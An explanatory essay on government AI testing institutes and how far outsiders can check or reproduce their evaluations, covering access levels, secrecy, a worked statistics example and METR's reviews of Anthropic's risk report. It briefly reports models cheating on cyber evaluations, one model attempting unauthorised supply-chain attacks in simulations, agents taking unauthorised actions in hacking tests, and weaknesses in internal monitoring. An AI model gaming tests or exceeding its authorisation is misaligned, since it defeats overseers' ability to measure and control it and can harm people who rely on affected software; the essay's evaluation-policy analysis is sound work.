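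UK AISI appears again in the card for Claude Mythos 5.2, which came out on 9 November, about a month after the White House reportedly dropped its objection to early British access. The outline of the card in Mowshowitz (2026), *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, includes a section on the institute's testing. This suggests that early access had resumed, though neither Anthropic nor the institute seems to have announced it. The section is in the alignment chapter, so it presumably covers how the model behaves and not what it knows about hacking or biology. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) confirms that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 again share one underlying model, so findings about its behaviour should largely apply to both.

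Less information is available about OpenAI's recent models. Kelly reported that UK AISI would not get access to GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which came out on 22 September, but OpenAI had not confirmed this.

Google has been less open about government testing than Anthropic. In August 2025 a group of British lawmakers complained that the company would not confirm whether UK AISI had tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to Fortune's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust* (2025). They also said the model's documentation gave no substantive detail about external tests. Google replied that it stood by its testing and reporting and was keeping its public commitments.

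The documents for Gemini 3 did not name the outside testers either, and Mowshowitz objected that readers could not tell whether a government institute was among them. Google DeepMind (2025) named three other organisations that test its models, Apollo Research, Vaultis and Dreadnode, in a post about its partnership with UK AISI. Google DeepMind's agreement with CAISI would have let the American centre test Gemini 4 before its release that autumn, but the agreement alone does not show that the centre did so.

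## Does state testing meet researchers' demands for reproducibility?

State testing meets some of the researchers' demands. The institutes' staff are independent of the developers, and they sometimes publish results the developers would not welcome. But the institutes can't give outsiders the models they test, and they rarely publish enough for anyone to repeat the work.

| Demand | Does state testing meet it? | Main obstacle |
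|---|---|---|
| Lasting access to the tested version | No | Developers control access and retire models |
| Published tasks, scaffold and scoring | Partly | Secret tasks, missing settings and transcripts |
| Testers the developer does not pick | Mostly | Developers can decline a test |
| Freedom to publish contrary results | Partly | Unpublished terms, and White House influence in the US |

### The four demands

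State testing does nothing to keep the tested version of a model available to outsiders. The American agreements give access only to the centre and its partner agencies, and no published term requires a developer to keep the tested version running. Anthropic's API no longer offers the version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet named in the 2024 report, so a team that obtained all the tasks and code today might have no model to run them on.

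UK AISI has done more than its American counterpart to publish its tools. It released its testing software, Inspect, as open source in April 2024 and added dozens of ready-made tests that November. In June 2026 it released more of its evaluation software, according to its list of posts. Outsiders can therefore build a scaffold from many of the same parts, but they still need the settings for each test. The institute found that raising the cap on computing power changes how capable a model appears and how fast the leading models seem to improve.

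Outsiders also need the transcripts. In July 2026 UK AISI reported finding cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. A reader who sees only a success rate can't tell whether the model solved the tasks as intended, unless the institute explains how it counted the cheating. In the United States, the government keeps the benchmarks under Executive Order 14409 classified, so no one without a security clearance can reproduce the tests.

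State testing comes closest to meeting the demand for testers whom the developer does not pick. Developers don't choose the institutes' staff, though they can leave an institute out of a launch, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5.1. Having many teams also has some value. Charnock and colleagues note that outside reviewers bring different expertise and methods, which can expose a developer's blind spots. But state testing adds only one or two teams, chosen by the government.

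UK AISI has a fairly good record on freedom to publish. On 28 September 2026 it reported that, in simulations, GPT-6 Astra attempted unauthorised supply-chain attacks (planting malicious code in software that other people rely on) more often than earlier OpenAI models did. The American centre seems to have less freedom, given the reported White House request to pause its public reports. The critical reports show that some unfavourable findings are published, but readers can't tell how many are not, because the institutes' terms are unpublished.

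### How deep the institutes' access goes

Charnock and colleagues describe three levels of access for outside testers, which combine access to the model with information about it:

- **AL1** is black-box access with minimal information. It might be enough for a minor update or a low-risk model.
- **AL2** is grey-box access with substantial information, for models that are significantly more capable than earlier ones.
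- **AL3** is white-box access with comprehensive information. It might suit a step change in ability, or a case where the decision to release a model depends on the test.

The institutes' publicly known access to models fits AL1. UK AISI's *Incident Report* says the institute can switch off developers' cyber filters because it is a "trusted testing partner", but that is still black-box access. The institute probably gets more information than AL1 implies. Anthropic has given government researchers internal security information, and by July 2026 UK AISI was stress-testing the monitors that frontier companies use internally.

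State testing is weaker on time. The EU's code of practice treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, far longer than the few days UK AISI had with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Charnock and colleagues warn that testers with three weeks or less usually can't design new methods or rerun failed tests. But if the window is longer, the developer may change the model significantly between the start of testing and the release.

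Moving up the levels would make the institutes' tests more rigorous but no easier for others to repeat. Suppose an institute fine-tunes a model on chemistry data to bring out hidden abilities, and its score rises from 30% to 60%. The higher score is a better guide to what a determined attacker could achieve with the weights. An outside team could reproduce the 30% score with only the prompts, the scaffold and ordinary access to the model, but for the 60% score it would also need the training data and permission to fine-tune the same snapshot. Deeper access for the state could therefore widen the gap between what the institutes know and what outsiders can check.

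### The case for relying on the institutes

The institutes see a model before release, while the developer can still fix a problem or delay the launch. They often get a version with reduced safeguards, so a low score is less likely to result from refusals. The AI Security Institute argued in 2024 that state-backed testers are uniquely able to use national security information. A tester who knows why a real weapons programme failed, for instance, could better judge whether a model's advice would have helped it. Secrecy also keeps an institute's tasks out of the next model's training data.

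Wider access also brings risks. Charnock and colleagues point out that a malicious tester with access to a model that never refuses requests could use it to help with a cyberattack, and that leaked test details could show attackers how to get around safeguards. They think companies can probably manage these risks. Such work can go wrong, as when AI agents took unauthorised actions in UK AISI's own hacking tests in July 2026, though AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. The institute has since improved its security and monitoring (AISI, 2026), and a university team running similar tests would need comparable protection.

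These arguments strongly support state testing of unreleased models and restricting access to versions without safeguards. They are much weaker as arguments against outside checks after release, because the institutes' head start no longer matters by then and repeating an ordinary black-box test doesn't require classified knowledge. Secret tasks also make an institute's mistakes harder to find.

### The case for openness

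Taylor (2026), in *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful*, argues that CAISI should publish a public tier of tests alongside the classified ones. Taylor helped set up the American institute in 2023 and now runs the company Axiomatic AI. The public tier would start with biodefence, child safety and the labelling of synthetic material, where NIST already works with outside groups. Federal agencies could then require evidence from these tests when they buy AI systems. The evidence would include what the testers checked, the method they used, and how uncertain the results were.

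Taylor answers the objection that published tests show adversaries what to evade by arguing that cryptography settled the issue decades ago. Taylor says the algorithms that protect federal systems are public, and that people trust the standards because NIST developed them in the open.

Cryptography is a good precedent for publishing methods, scoring rules and error margins, but a poor one for publishing every task. A good cipher stays secure when everyone knows the algorithm, because its security depends on a secret key, but a test question can lose its value once a model has trained on the answer. An institute could still publish old tasks after replacing them.

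Another option is controlled access for vetted academics. Charnock and colleagues describe "structured access", in which testers use some grey-box and white-box tools through an interface while the weights stay on the developer's servers. Accounts can expire, logs can record each tester's actions, and the most sensitive documents can stay in an on-site reading room. The same controls could work for a university team.

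This would take up developers' staff time, and confidentiality agreements could limit what the academics publish. If the developer does the vetting, the academics may be competent and honest, but they are still testers whom the developer picked. Stable access for outsiders does make it harder for developers to get away with reporting only their best runs.

### An invented example

Suppose an institute tests a model before release and reports that it solved 18 of 40 hacking tasks (45%). An outside team can't get the tasks or the version tested, so it writes 40 tasks of its own and runs them on a later version, which solves 12 (30%). The lower score alone doesn't show that the institute was wrong, because both the tasks and the model version changed.

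The gap is 15 percentage points. Its standard error is the square root of (0.45 × 0.55 ÷ 40 + 0.30 × 0.70 ÷ 40), or about 10.7 points. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a margin of about 21 points, so the 95% interval runs from about −6 to +36. Because the interval includes zero, chance alone could explain the gap. A change in the model, harder tasks, or an error by either team could also explain it.

Using more tasks would reduce only the random error. With success rates like these, each team would need about 160 tasks to have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of 15 percentage points, and even then neither team would know what had caused the difference.

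With access to the snapshot, tasks, scaffold and scoring, the outside team could separate the explanations:

1. It runs the institute's tasks on the original snapshot. A score near 18 would mean that the result returns. A much lower score would suggest an error or a difference in setup, and the transcripts could help show which.
2. It runs the institute's tasks on the later version. A clear drop would point to a change in the model.
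3. It runs its own tasks on the original snapshot. If the score is again about 12, its tasks are probably harder than the institute's.

The first two runs use the same tasks, so the team can compare them task by task, which reduces the role of chance. Running each task several times would reduce it further.

### When three institutes tested the same model

One exercise shows how much this kind of sharing can settle. In October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes ran the same public benchmarks on Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta. *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*, from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, reports the results.

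The first benchmark, GSM8K, consists of school mathematics problems. All three teams showed the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step, and the American and Singaporean teams used the same eight. Yet Singapore got 89.9%, while UK AISI got 94.8% and US AISI 96.4%. The teams then shared their code and output logs and read the transcripts together. They traced the differences to how their software extracted answers and to limits on the length of the model's reasoning. Singapore's corrected score was 96.2%.

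On SQuAD2.0, a reading test that includes unanswerable questions, the teams deliberately wrote different prompts. US AISI asked the model to reason step by step and spent extra time improving its instructions. On a scale that combines precision and recall, the model scored 82.7 in US AISI's test, 77.5 in Singapore's and 73.3 in UK AISI's. This gap of more than nine points could have arisen without any team making a mistake.

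Both disagreements arose even though Llama's weights were public. The teams resolved the first one using code, logs and transcripts. The institutes left out much of this kind of material when they published their tests of Claude and o1 soon afterwards. An outsider who saw only the three original mathematics scores could not have known that Singapore's software had made its score too low.

### Open-weight models are easier to check

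UK AISI's later work on open-weight models is partly repeatable. The institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well as the best closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025.

Outsiders can run the same two open models, and the institute reported some important settings. It used 70 short hacking tasks, with five attempts at each and a limit of 2.5 million tokens (the small units of text that models process) per attempt. It also ran each model ten times on a simulated company network, where a full attack takes 32 steps, with up to 100 million tokens per run. At the developers' advertised prices, ten such runs would cost about $460 with GLM-5.2 and $12 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, which many university teams could afford.

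But an exact reproduction would also need the tasks and the scaffold, which the post does not include. The institute used unnamed outside companies to host the open models. This could matter because the Llama exercise listed both hosting and the compression of a model's weights to save memory as things that can change a score. The size of the gap also depends on closed models, such as Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, which Anthropic can withdraw.

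Replication is more realistic. A second team could run its own hacking tasks on the same open models and on whichever closed ones remain available, then see whether it finds a similar gap. The team might get higher scores for the open models, since AISI made no special effort to bring out their best performance.

### When a reviewer sees more than the reader

Private access can improve a reviewer's judgement while leaving readers unable to check it. In October 2026 the nonprofit evaluator METR reviewed a section of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), working from the internal version rather than the redacted public one.

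In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) tentatively agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low. They attributed this mainly to the models' limited abilities, and less to safeguards and training. Based on examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Readers can't see those examples, so they can't judge whether the reviewers drew the right conclusion from them.

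METR based this review only on the report, so the review was neither a reproduction nor a replication. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact it but did neither, and Jurkovic and colleagues say they changed none of their conclusions during Anthropic's check.

The problem was greater in November, when METR published a study based on much more private data. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that catastrophic risk was low but considers it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Outsiders can't settle this substantial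 disagreement without the evidence.

METR was at least allowed to say whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether its own findings depended on the redacted material. It used this right to list important evidence that it could not discuss. UK AISI told readers much less in 2024, saying only that it was not publishing its biology findings.

### What developers promise

Developers could promise outside checks in their safety frameworks, the policies that describe how they manage catastrophic risks, but the existing promises are weak overall. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 companies' frameworks on 65 criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, with Anthropic highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%. A company that matched the best existing practice on every criterion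 would score 54%.

These totals cover far more than third-party replication, so they are only indirect evidence about it. The findings on oversight are more relevant. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero even for involving internal auditors. The scores measure companies' written commitments, and some companies may do more in practice.

Written promises can have legal force. Stelling and colleagues note that California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, although it is unclear what counts as a violation. A promise to keep a tested snapshot available for two years would be fairly easy to enforce, unlike a promise to support outside testing "as appropriate".
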